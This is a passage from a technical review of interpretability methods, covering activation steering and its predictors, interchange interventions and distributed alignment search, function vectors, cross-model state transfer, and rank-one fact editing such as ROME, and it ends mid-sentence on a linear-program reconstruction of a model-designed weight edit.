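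The result for sensitivity (λ) is harder to interpret. The pooled correlation between λ and the steering effect is −0.71, and the correlations within individual families range from −0.73 to −0.99. Billa concludes that steering is unpredictable at highly sensitive layers because the hidden states there are unstable, but depth could explain the pattern just as well. For arithmetic prompts, λ falls at every step from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, the layers where the answer becomes readable. Billa reports a control for depth only for linear accuracy, so the correlation with λ is not evidence that sensitivity matters beyond depth.

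λ probably falls partly because hidden states tend to get longer with depth, and the final normalisation divides by their length. A push of fixed size therefore changes the logits about half as much when the state is twice as long. Dividing the response by the relative size of the push would remove this effect.

The negative correlation also does not contradict Ayyub and Strand, who steered successfully along highly sensitive directions. λ is averaged over random directions and compared across layers, while they searched for particular directions between two layers. Testing whether sensitivity predicts steerability across directions would require measuring both for many vectors of equal length at a single layer.

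### Reading and writing through the same matrix

At late layers, the logit lens may predict single-token steering almost by construction. Let w be the target token's row of the unembedding matrix, and let d be the mean hidden state on prompts with the target answer minus the mean on other prompts. Ignoring normalisation, w·d is the difference between the target's average logit-lens scores on the two sets of prompts. Adding d also raises the target's logit directly by w·d, because the residual stream carries d to the final layer unless a later layer removes it.

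Suppose the lens gives "Paris" an average score of 9 on prompts about Paris and 3 on prompts about London. Adding d to the activations for a London prompt then raises the logit of "Paris" by 6 through the direct route, even if the remaining layers don't respond. The prediction succeeds because the lens and the intervention both use w.

Billa presents this shared route as the reason the method works, and it is a good reason when the task is choosing where to promote a single word. The comparison with the tuned lens, which learns a correction for the remaining layers, fits the same explanation. On Gemma 2 2B, the uncorrected lens chose a layer with at least 99.7% of the best possible effect for four of five families. The layers chosen by the tuned lens gave less than half of the best possible effect for three of those four, all except geography. If steering worked mostly through the remaining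 layers, we would expect the tuned lens to do better, because it accounts for them.

The shared route matters much less in the middle of a network. On Llama 3.1 8B, linear accuracy is zero for roughly the first 70–80% of the layers and peaks between layers 25 and 31. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that average steerability on the same model peaked at layer 13 of 32, so zero linear accuracy does not rule out steering a broad behaviour with a difference of means. Billa's own refusal experiment, on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, used separability instead of the logit lens. Separability correlated with the steering effect at 0.945 over eight layers, though both also rise with depth.

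### Clean separation of the wrong thing

However, separation does not guarantee that steering will work. Billa trained linear probes that classified the answers with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a probe can find a separating direction that has little to do with how the model uses the information.

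Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a more striking case in the same family of models. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A linear probe distinguished the two perfectly from layer 5 on. Yet adding the difference-of-means vector made the model refuse less and invent more answers. This vector was almost perpendicular (cosine −0.06) to a refusal direction they built from the output matrix.

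The contrast was between real and invented entities, not between refusing and inventing an answer. Its perfect separation shows that the model detects unfamiliar names, but this may not be what makes it refuse. A fairer test of the separation measures would compare hidden states just before refusals with those just before invented answers. The result still shows a weakness in the measures, since they measure how cleanly the two sides of a contrast separate but not whether the contrast captures the intended behaviour.

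A low cosine between the direction that detects a behaviour and the one that controls it doesn't predict whether the behaviour is steerable, because the cosine can be low for steerable behaviours too. Galeone and colleagues stopped a model from putting code fences around JSON by adding a direction built from the output matrix. That direction was nearly perpendicular to one built from hidden states with and without the fences, much as in the refusal case.

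*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar gap for individual coordinates. How well a coordinate detects a concept and how strongly the output matrix associates it with producing that concept have a rank correlation of only 0.01 to 0.11. Writing to the coordinates that the output matrix associates with producing the concept made it appear in fluent text 60–77% of the time across four models. This supports using the output matrix for more than the next token, although the method, unlike a fixed steering vector, stops writing once the concept appears.

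Some results are also hard to explain by output alignment. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three models towards 150 concepts. Steering succeeded in 7–15% of attempts for surface features such as emojis or capital letters, compared with 13–30% for discourse features such as asking a clarifying question. If closeness to particular output tokens were the main requirement, emojis should have been among the easiest targets. Steering towards emojis may often fail because a vector that keeps promoting them can easily produce a reply made only of emojis, which counts as a failure.

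The Jacobian, J, could reconcile the two accounts. For a small push along μ, a target logit changes by approximately w·Jμ. Separation affects how well μ estimates the intended direction, but contains no information about J. The logit lens includes w but treats J as the identity, which is most reasonable near the end of the network. On this view, steering needs both a vector that captures the behaviour and later layers that carry its effect to the output.

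### Steering briefly to make a prediction

A short test of the vector includes the effect of the later layers, and it can still take much less compute than generating and judging full answers. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, strongly amplify one sparse-autoencoder feature during a single pass on the prompt "In my experience,". The output score measures how much this promotes the tokens that the logit lens associates with the feature. An input score measures how often those tokens activate the feature. Features rarely score high on both.

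Features with high output scores are mostly in late layers, so depth could again be responsible. Arad and colleagues therefore repeated the test within the later layers of two Gemma 2 models. Keeping only the features with high scores raised the average number of related tokens per 20-token continuation from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This is useful evidence about directions at similar depths, although the score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. On AxBench, where a judge assesses the answers, filtering by output score raised the steering result at layer 20 of the 9B model from 0.293 to 0.546. Each AxBench concept comes from one feature, so removing a feature also drops its concept from the average without making that concept easier to steer.

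Fan and colleagues generate up to six tokens with the steered model, run the same tokens through the unsteered model, and compare the hidden states across layers. A classifier uses the differences to predict whether the full answer will show too little of the concept, succeed, or become incoherent. For difference-of-means vectors, its macro-F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was about 0.80 on concepts seen in training and 0.72 on new ones. Steering success can therefore be predicted fairly well from the first few tokens, but only after steering has begun.

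Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, use no activations. They measure how crowded a feature's direction is by other directions in the autoencoder's dictionary. The rank correlation between crowding and the amount of steering a feature needed was as high as 0.55 in absolute value. On Qwen3-8B, crowding predicted whether a feature would respond, but not how much steering the responsive features needed, and the prediction weakened in deep layers.

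### An experiment that would decide

To find out how much of the logit lens's success comes from the shared matrix, an experimenter could block the direct route by adding αv at some layer and subtracting the same αv from the final hidden state, just before the last normalisation. Any effect that remains must come from how the later layers responded. In the Paris example, if steering raised the logit by 6.5 and the direct route supplied 6 of that, only about 0.5 would remain.

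The experimenter would measure the full and remaining effects at every layer for many concepts, including single words and broad behaviours. Every vector should have the same length relative to the hidden state, and the main outcome should be a logit difference, so that the result doesn't depend on vector length or the starting probability. The experimenter would then compare how well the signal-to-noise ratio, d′, linear accuracy and w·Jμ predict steerability, with separate controls for each layer and concept.

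If linear accuracy predicts the full effect but not the remaining effect, its success comes mainly from the shared matrix. If it predicts both and separation adds nothing, alignment with the output is the better explanation. Separation would be better supported if it predicted the remaining effect at middle layers, where linear accuracy is zero. Repeating the test with equally well-separated vectors, some from the intended contrast and some from an unrelated one, would show whether separation predicts control of the behaviour or only the quality of the estimate.

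## Does the network compute from the edited value?

Suppose a language model works out (2 + 3) × 4 step by step, and an experimenter edits the hidden state that stores the 5 so that it stores 7. If the model then answers 28 instead of 20, its later layers may have multiplied 7 by 4, or the edit may just have made the token "28" more likely. The experimenter can distinguish these explanations by replacing "× 4" with "− 1" and making the same edit. A model that computes from the edited value should now answer 6, but an edit that just promotes "28" will still make that token more likely. State use means that later computation operates on the edited value according to its meaning, so here it requires the answer 6.

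Few of the steering experiments described so far include such a test. Gurnee and colleagues came close when they replaced France with China and checked the answers about the capital, language and continent. Interpretability researchers also have a more formal version of the test, which starts from a guess about the algorithm the network uses.

### Swapping one variable

An interchange intervention is activation patching with a prediction attached. The experimenter writes down a simple algorithm for the task, swaps one of its variables between two inputs, and checks whether the matching swap inside the network gives the same output. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrate this with the carry in two-digit addition:

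1. The base prompt is "17+25=". The units add up to 12, so the algorithm writes 2 and carries 1. The tens add up to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 42.
2. The source prompt is "30+47=". The units add up to 7, so the carry is 0, and the answer is 77.
3. The experimenter reruns the algorithm on the base prompt with the carry set to 0. The tens now add up to 3, and the answer is 32.
4. The experimenter runs the network on the source prompt, saves the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the carry, writes it into the run on the base prompt, and checks whether the network answers 32.

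32 is not the correct answer to either prompt. A patch that copied the source's answer would give 77, and a patch with no effect would leave 42, so an answer of 32 is much better evidence that the network uses the edited value than a change of answer alone. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap.

### Distributed alignment search

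The difficulty is in finding the part of the hidden state that holds the carry, which may not be a set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping in the source's first input should give "yes", because both inputs are then 1. If the experimenter assumes that h₁ stores the first input and swaps it, h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, and the network answers "no".

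The network stores the first input across both units because its weights rotate the input by 20°. If the experimenter rotates the hidden state back by 20°, swaps the first coordinate and reapplies the 20° rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "yes".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation by gradient descent. Let h_b and h_s be the hidden states on the base and source prompts, and let A be a matrix with r perpendicular rows of length 1. The swap is

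h′ = h_b + AᵀA(h_s − h_b)

This copies the source's component in an r-dimensional subspace into the base and leaves everything perpendicular to the subspace unchanged. The experimenter chooses a layer, a token position and r, and starts from a random A. For many base–source pairs, the algorithm determines the answer the network should give after the swap. Training adjusts A to make those answers more likely, while the network's weights stay frozen.

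Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a small network that takes two pairs of objects and returns true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. DAS reached an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that first compares the objects within each pair and then combines the two results. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60%.

However, a perfect score does not show which variable the subspace holds. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS also reached 100% for the relation between two words, such as "dog" entailing "mammal". A further search inside that subspace split it almost perfectly into one part for each word. The hidden state therefore seems to have stored the two words, with later layers computing the relation. The comparisons in the small network did not split this way.

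### Scores on a shared benchmark

MIB uses fixed base–source pairs and drops any pair containing a prompt that the model answers incorrectly without intervention. For its baselines, MIB tests a few token positions at each layer and keeps the best one. It reports the average IIA over layers and the IIA at the best layer.

One of its tasks is multiple choice, where the variable is the position of the correct option. Suppose the base prompt labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct, while the source prompt labels them K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer A, the fourth label in the base prompt, whereas copying the source's answer would give D.

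*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) compares DAS with a useful baseline, a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. The table gives IIA in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| What the experimenter swaps | Position, Gemma 2 2B | Position, Llama 3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma 2 2B | Carry, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | 26 (26) |
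| Whole hidden state | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| DAS subspace | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |

The random subspace scores well above zero, probably because some pairs require no change of answer. Compared with that baseline, there is strong evidence that both models use the position but weak evidence that Gemma uses a carry, where DAS beats the random subspace by only 5 points on average. Gemma may add numbers in some other way, or it may store the carry outside the locations DAS searched.

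Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA depends only on the answer that the algorithm predicts, not on how the algorithm arrives at it. In their method, the experimenter lists the possible answers and how a swap should change them, and the target comes from the model's own output on the source prompt. Using the model's output matters when the model is wrong. They trained swaps in Gemma 2 2B on natural science questions. In pairs where the model had answered the source question incorrectly, swaps trained on the model's own answer distribution carried the wrong answer over 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for swaps trained on the correct answers. A hidden state reflects the model's answer, so training on correct answers aims at a slightly different target.

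They also tested whether subspaces that work well for swapping also work well for steering. A small linear controller wrote a requested position into the subspace without any source prompt. When they trained the subspace and the controller together, the model gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time, compared with 81.7% for a DAS subspace of the same size and 34.2% for a random subspace. For the carry, joint training reached only 63.7%, where chance is 50%. Subspaces found by swapping are thus useful for steering, but training for steering as well gives better ones.

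Whether a model uses an edited value can also depend on the prompt that receives it. Muratore and Mathis tested subspaces trained on letter-labelled prompts on prompts with digit labels. A digit-labelled source moved the model's answer on a letter-labelled prompt to the correct position in 92–96% of pairs. When the prompt receiving the edit had digit labels, the model followed the source in only 45–49% of pairs. It answers such prompts correctly 95% of the time, so it presumably has another way to find the answer there.

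### When the map does the work

The formal theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) allows any invertible map from the hidden state to a new set of variables, not only a rotation. A more flexible map could find variables that the network stores along curves. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that allowing any invertible map makes the test uninformative. Under fairly mild assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solve the task, some invertible map gives a perfect IIA.

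Two of the assumptions explain why. The first is that different inputs produce different hidden states, so a complicated enough map can recover the whole input from the hidden state. The second is that every possible output has some hidden state that produces it, so the inverse map can return a state that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only turns the returned state into an output.

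The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". On Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do this task, the maps reached an IIA of 100%. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained model.

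Linear maps can also score above chance on an untrained network. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks, IIA stayed at chance for small hidden layers but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A good control is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. A high score on the copy would show that the map can produce the result by itself.

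The objection matters in practice because more flexible training raises benchmark scores. In a 2025 competition based on MIB, one team added non-linear steps to DAS. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average IIA for the country a city is in from 58% to 70%, though it did not help with the carry. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, who organised the competition, warn in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that the map may have learned the variable itself, and they ask for more controls. The team's larger non-linear module was active only during training, so the objection may apply less to it than to the maps that Sutter and colleagues used.

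Testing only linear maps may miss little in language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. A loop like that of the weekdays is not necessarily a counterexample, because a linear swap with r = 2 can replace the whole plane that contains the loop.

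### Right answers through unused pathways

A linear swap can also mislead because it joins part of one hidden state to the rest of another, a combination the network might never produce on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push hidden states outside their natural distribution. They call this shift pernicious if it activates pathways that the network does not use on ordinary inputs, since the intervention can then give the expected answer by the wrong mechanism. The shift is harmless if it does not affect what later layers compute.

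In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to test how easily this happens. A planted pathway responds only when the input to a later MLP moves further in some direction than it does on any benchmark prompt, so the models' normal behaviour on those prompts does not change. They then trained DAS to switch the models' choice between "he" and "she". For pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81–100% of the successful swaps depended mainly on the planted pathway.

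On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural hidden state did worse than chance at identifying swaps that worked through a planted pathway, because those swaps tended to be closer to natural states than the others. A better check restricts every later neuron to its range in ordinary runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. This check worked well when single neurons left their usual range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

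In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting where Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the subspace that carries the variable. Interventions in ordinary experiments therefore seem to rarely work through pathways the model doesn't normally use, at least in the form this check can detect. But any search optimized only for the right answer, whether for a DAS subspace or a steering vector, will use such a pathway if one is available.

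### Editing a running state

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) report the strictest test of state use so far in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained a model on a task with known rules, edited one value partway through, and checked whether the next step followed from the edited value.

Each state in their task has a region (one of four letters) and a phase (P or R). The prompt gives a starting state and a list of moves, and the model must report the final state. The region depends only on how often each move occurs, but the phase also depends on their order, so the model cannot work out the phase by counting moves. Making move Q and then move T, for instance, leads to the same region as T and then Q, but to the opposite phase. Shih and colleagues used two sets of rules, Q8 and D8, which change the region identically but the phase differently. For example,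 making move T twice returns the region to its starting value under both, but flips the phase only under Q8.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the state after every move. The edit takes place at layer 12 of 28, at the token where the text gives the current phase:

h′ = h + Π(μ_new − μ_old)

μ_old is the average hidden state for the current region and phase, and μ_new is the average for the same region with the opposite phase. Π keeps only the part of their difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace, so this is a rank-16 edit. Shih and colleagues built the subspace from such differences in separate data. The edit does not change the text, which may still read "R" while the hidden state encodes P.

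Suppose the next move flips the phase. Starting from the written R, the next phase would be P, but starting from the edited P, it would be R. Register agreement is the share of cases in which the model's next phase follows from the edited state. Counterfactual Update Selectivity (CUS) subtracts the share in which it follows from the original state:

CUS = P(next phase follows from the edited state) − P(next phase follows from the original state)

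Shih and colleagues score only cases where the two predictions differ. CUS is 1 if the model always continues from the edited state and −1 if it always continues from the original one.

Register agreement was 0.80 under Q8 and 0.91 under D8, which gives CUS values of 0.595 and 0.825. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or perpendicular to the chosen subspace, gave an agreement of about 0.02, as expected if the model continued from the original state. Replacing the whole hidden state worked no better than the rank-16 edit. One dimension was enough for the full effect under Q8, and two under D8.

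Agreement could be high even if the edit supplies a particular next phase instead of a current one. The move-swap test checks this by keeping the edited state fixed and changing the next move, in cases where the two moves lead to different phases. The model's answer matched the phase for the move it was given more often than the phase for the alternative move, by 0.57 under Q8 and 0.68 under D8.

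Another test replaces the average with a real hidden state from a different run. That state has the desired phase, but in its own run it led to a different next phase from the one the current move requires. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases under Q8 and 90% under D8. If the edit had merely copied over the other run's continuation, the model would have produced that run's next phase.

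The results also hold in Mistral-7B, where register agreement was 0.93 and 0.94, and scores on the two further tests ranged from 0.84 to 0.89. When the Qwen model wrote its own list of states, the edit carried through to the final answer in 72% of cases under Q8 and 85% under D8. These figures exclude runs where the model made a mistake before the edit.

This is very good evidence that the model uses the state, but the model was trained to do so. The original Qwen model, and a copy fine-tuned on the same moves with only the final answers, stayed at chance. The edited token is also the written phase, so the edit in effect gives later layers a different letter from the one in the text. Values that a model never writes down, such as its tendency to refuse, may not work this way.

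### Function vectors

Shih and colleagues then asked whether ordinary steering also produces a state that the model uses. They tested function vectors, a kind of steering vector that Todd and colleagues introduced to make a model perform a task. To build one for translation, an experimenter gives the model ten examples such as "dog → perro" and a new word to translate. A second prompt contains the same words, but with the answers shuffled. The experimenter finds the attention heads whose outputs most improve the answer when copied into the shuffled prompt, then averages those outputs over many correct prompts to get the function vector. Adding this vector to the hidden state at the last token of a shuffled prompt should restore the model's ability to translate.

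In the Q8 model, a vector built this way produced the intended next phase in 64% of held-out cases, not far below the 80% for the rank-16 edit. But the median cosine similarity between the two edits was only 0.25, and at most about 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace that holds the phase. Two edits can evidently have similar effects on behaviour while changing the hidden state differently.

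For ordinary language tasks, no known rule determines what should follow from an edited state. Shih and colleagues therefore tested the weaker idea that a function vector recreates the hidden state the model naturally has when it performs the task. If so, copying that natural state into the shuffled prompt should work, and the vector should still work when scaled down to the size of the natural change. They chose one setting per model where steering was effective: changing present-tense verbs to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B, and translating English into Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B.

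The score measures how much an intervention raises the log probability of the target answer relative to an alternative. A score of 1 means the gain equals that from copying the correct prompt's hidden states into the last token at the chosen layer and every later layer.

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural state at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
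| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the same length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Both predictions failed. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Llama, no other direction of the same length had a comparable effect, but in Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the right one. A large effect on the answer is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents the task, even when a random vector has a much smaller effect.

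One possible reason for the failure is that the tested layers are too early. Shih and colleagues added the vectors at layers 7 and 8, but the vectors come from heads in later layers. The model may not yet have worked out the task at layers 7 and 8. If so, the natural change there would be small, and copying it would do little. The vector might then supply early what the heads normally write later. Even so, the steering is not natural, because the chosen strengths, 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama, make the vector several times stronger than the heads' usual output.

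Further experiments on four language tasks also fit the idea that the push has to last. Shih and colleagues added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited until around layer 22 in Qwen or layer 18 in Llama, so the layers in between had not turned the push into a task state that lasted without the vector. Adding the vector only after the last layer did almost nothing (−0.03 and 0.06), which suggests that the effect does not come from the vector acting directly through the output matrix. However, they treat the experiment that includes this comparison as inconclusive because another of its conditions missed a numerical tolerance.

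The comparison with natural states covers only two selected combinations of model and task, and the copied state replaces only one token's state at one layer. The model might represent the task at another position, across several positions, or in later layers. The results show that steering can work without recreating the natural state at the place of the edit, but they do not rule out that function vectors sometimes lead to state use.

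### Using another model's hidden state

The natural state did much better in a test of factual recall, even when it came from a different model. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave one language model, the recipient, a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is". They then took another model's hidden state at "France", converted it, and replaced the recipient's state at "Germany" with it. If the recipient then answers "Paris", it has used a representation that it did not produce.

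The conversion is a rotation and a single scale factor:

z′ = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A)

Here z_A is the donor model's hidden state, μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average states, R is the rotation and s is the scale. A formula gives R and s directly from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models recall correctly. Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 models of 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, using facts about subjects left out of the fit.

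The converted states gave a median accuracy of 41%, about three quarters of the 55% from swapping in the recipient's own state for "France". Controls such as random rotations never exceeded 2.2%. Converting the states through a third model, one rotation after another, kept a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy.

The objection from Sutter and colleagues largely doesn't apply to these results. The rotation is calculated with a formula that matches the geometry of the two models' hidden states, without optimising the recipient's answers, so there is little room for the rotation to carry out the task itself. Using a more flexible map also rarely helped. A small trained network did significantly better than the rotation in one of the 20 pairs and significantly worse in 11.

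It is less clear what the recipient does with the converted state. Cheng and colleagues describe it as a key that later layers use to look up the answer in the recipient's own weights. In their example, however, the words "The capital of" come before the country, so the donor's state at "France" may already contain "Paris". The same doubt applies to their finding that converted states recover 18% of what they call dark memories, facts that the recipient stores but fails to recall. A stricter test would take the state from a prompt that mentions France without asking about it, and use that one state to answer questions about its capital, currency and language.

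## How do weight editing and concept erasure compare with steering?

Steering stops when the experimenter stops adding the vector, while an edit to the weights stays in the model. The two kinds of edit are nevertheless closely related. Let W be the output matrix of an MLP and a the vector of neuron activations that W multiplies, so that the module normally adds Wa to the residual stream. Suppose someone adds to W the matrix vuᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢuⱼ. This matrix has rank one, because every column is a multiple of v. The module's output becomes

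(W + vuᵀ)a = Wa + (u·a)v

The edited layer therefore adds v to the hidden state with strength u·a. This strength depends on the input, whereas in ordinary steering the experimenter chooses one strength α for every input. For example, if u is (2, 0, −1), the activations a = (0.5, 3, 0) give a strength of 1, and a = (0.5, 3, 1) gives a strength of 0.

Neurons already work in much the same way. Each adds a fixed column of W to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a context-gated steering vector. Any change to W is a sum of rank-one terms, so finetuning the whole matrix amounts to adding many vectors, each with its own input-dependent strength.

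### Rank-one fact editing

The best-known use of a rank-one edit is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To make a model place the Colosseum in Paris, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on several texts that end in "the Colosseum", and average the neuron activations a at the last token of the name. This average is the key, k.
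2. Use gradient descent to find a vector z that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP produced z at that token instead of Wk. A penalty discourages changes to what the model takes the Colosseum to be.
3. Change W so that the key k produces z.

Step 2 is steering with an optimised vector, since it adds v = z − Wk to one hidden state. Step 3 makes that vector appear without anyone adding it, by using

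u = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C is the average of aaᵀ over ordinary text. This gives u·k = 1, so the edited matrix turns k into exactly z. Many other choices of u would do that too, but this one has the smallest average squared strength on ordinary text.

Suppose the layer has two neurons whose squared activations average 4 and 0.25, the product of their activations averages zero, and k is (2, 1). The formula gives u = (0.1, 0.8). A simpler choice, k divided by its squared length, gives u = (0.4, 0.2), which also has a strength of 1 at k. But on another name with activations (2, 0), the simpler edit has a strength of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for ROME. ROME relies mostly on the second neuron because that neuron is less active on other text.

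Even a perfect u cannot separate questions about the same landmark when the name comes first. In a language model, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at "Colosseum" are identical in "The Colosseum is in" and "The Colosseum was built by". The edit adds the same vector in both cases, and only later layers can prevent it from changing the answer about the builder.

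### What the editing scores measure

Researchers usually judge a fact edit by three scores. Meng and colleagues computed them on CounterFact, their dataset of false facts to insert:

| Score | What it measures | Example after moving the Colosseum to Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | How often the new answer beats the old one on the edited prompt | "Paris" beats "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in" |
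| Generalisation | The same, on paraphrases | "Paris" beats "Rome" after "To see the Colosseum, fly to" |
| Specificity | How often the correct answer still wins for related subjects | "Rome" beats "Paris" after "The Pantheon is in" |

On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% for efficacy, 96% for generalisation and 75% for specificity. The unedited model's specificity was 78%, so ROME did little damage by this measure. Ordinary finetuning also reached 100% efficacy, but its specificity was only 40%.

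Efficacy measures movement towards a target, but crudely, because an edit counts as a complete success even if it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.02 and "Rome" 0.01. Generalisation measures stability across contexts. Specificity measures one kind of unintended side effect. In the algebra, it tests whether u·a stays small where the edit should have no effect.

None of the three scores measures state use. If the model computes from the new location, it should also change its answers about the river and the local language. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested such consequences with a benchmark of 5,000 edits. Editing methods, including ROME, often failed to update the related facts, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. An edit can therefore score high on efficacy and generalisation while changing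 little beyond one answer.

### Does finding a fact help to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the subject's token vectors until the model could no longer recall the fact, then restored the clean hidden state at one layer and position. The resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer, called the tracing effect, was largest for MLPs in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. This seemed a good reason to edit there.

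In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this reasoning on individual facts. They traced facts from CounterFact in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited the same facts at various layers. They scored each edit by the share of the possible gain it achieved:

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new answer. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is 0.75.

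Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to edit there, as they should have been if tracing found the best place to edit. ROME works well at that layer on this model, but the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. The layer alone predicted success far better than the tracing effect did. Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely, for example by training the model to recall the true answer from a noisy subject. Even in the most favourable version, the tracing effect explained only about 3% more of the variance than the layer did.

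The residual stream may explain why editing a layer can work even if the fact is stored elsewhere. Later layers receive the sum of earlier layers' outputs, so an edit can add enough evidence for "Paris" to outweigh the evidence for "Rome" without changing the weights that produced the evidence for "Rome". Edits would then work best where the stream is easiest to change, which may not be where the model stores the fact.

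Later work suggests that location matters more for how durable an edit is. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, restricted edits to the MLPs that look up a fact. These edits held up better under different question formats, and against attempts to retrain the old fact, than edits placed by methods that trace effects on the output. Models also seem to retrieve a fact in several ways. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. Removing an old answer is harder than installing a new one, which can be done by writing a single vector.

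### An edit that stops a model looping

A language model designed a more recent rank-one edit. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics without using gradients. Before the edit, Qwen repeated itself until it reached the token limit on 93% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition questions. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, which reduced that share to 33% and raised Qwen's MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1%.

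Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the edit from Astra's logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. It subtracted the average hidden state for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones and rescaled the difference to length 1. The result, v, is an ordinary difference-of-means direction. Astra then changed columns of the MLP output matrix in two layers:

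wⱼ → wⱼ − α(v·wⱼ)v

This is the rank-one edit again, with uⱼ = −α(v·wⱼ) for the changed columns and 0 for the rest. If all columns change, the strength u·a equals −α times the amount the MLP would have written along v. For example, if the MLP would have written 2 units in the looping direction, it writes 0 with α = 1 and −10 with α = 6.

On practice problems, changing every column with α = 1 raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, and α = 3 raised it to 48%. Changing only the 64 columns per layer that contributed most to looping, with α = 6, gave 55%. A random direction gave 12.5%, so the choice of v mattered. Each figure comes from a fresh batch of problems, so small differences between them are unreliable.

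Astra found v in 15 minutes but spent about 8 hours choosing u. Barry noticed that u·a is linear in u, so a standard optimisation method can choose u instead. He looked for the u with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies

u·a ≤ −δ at looping tokens, and |u·a| ≤ ε at productive tokens

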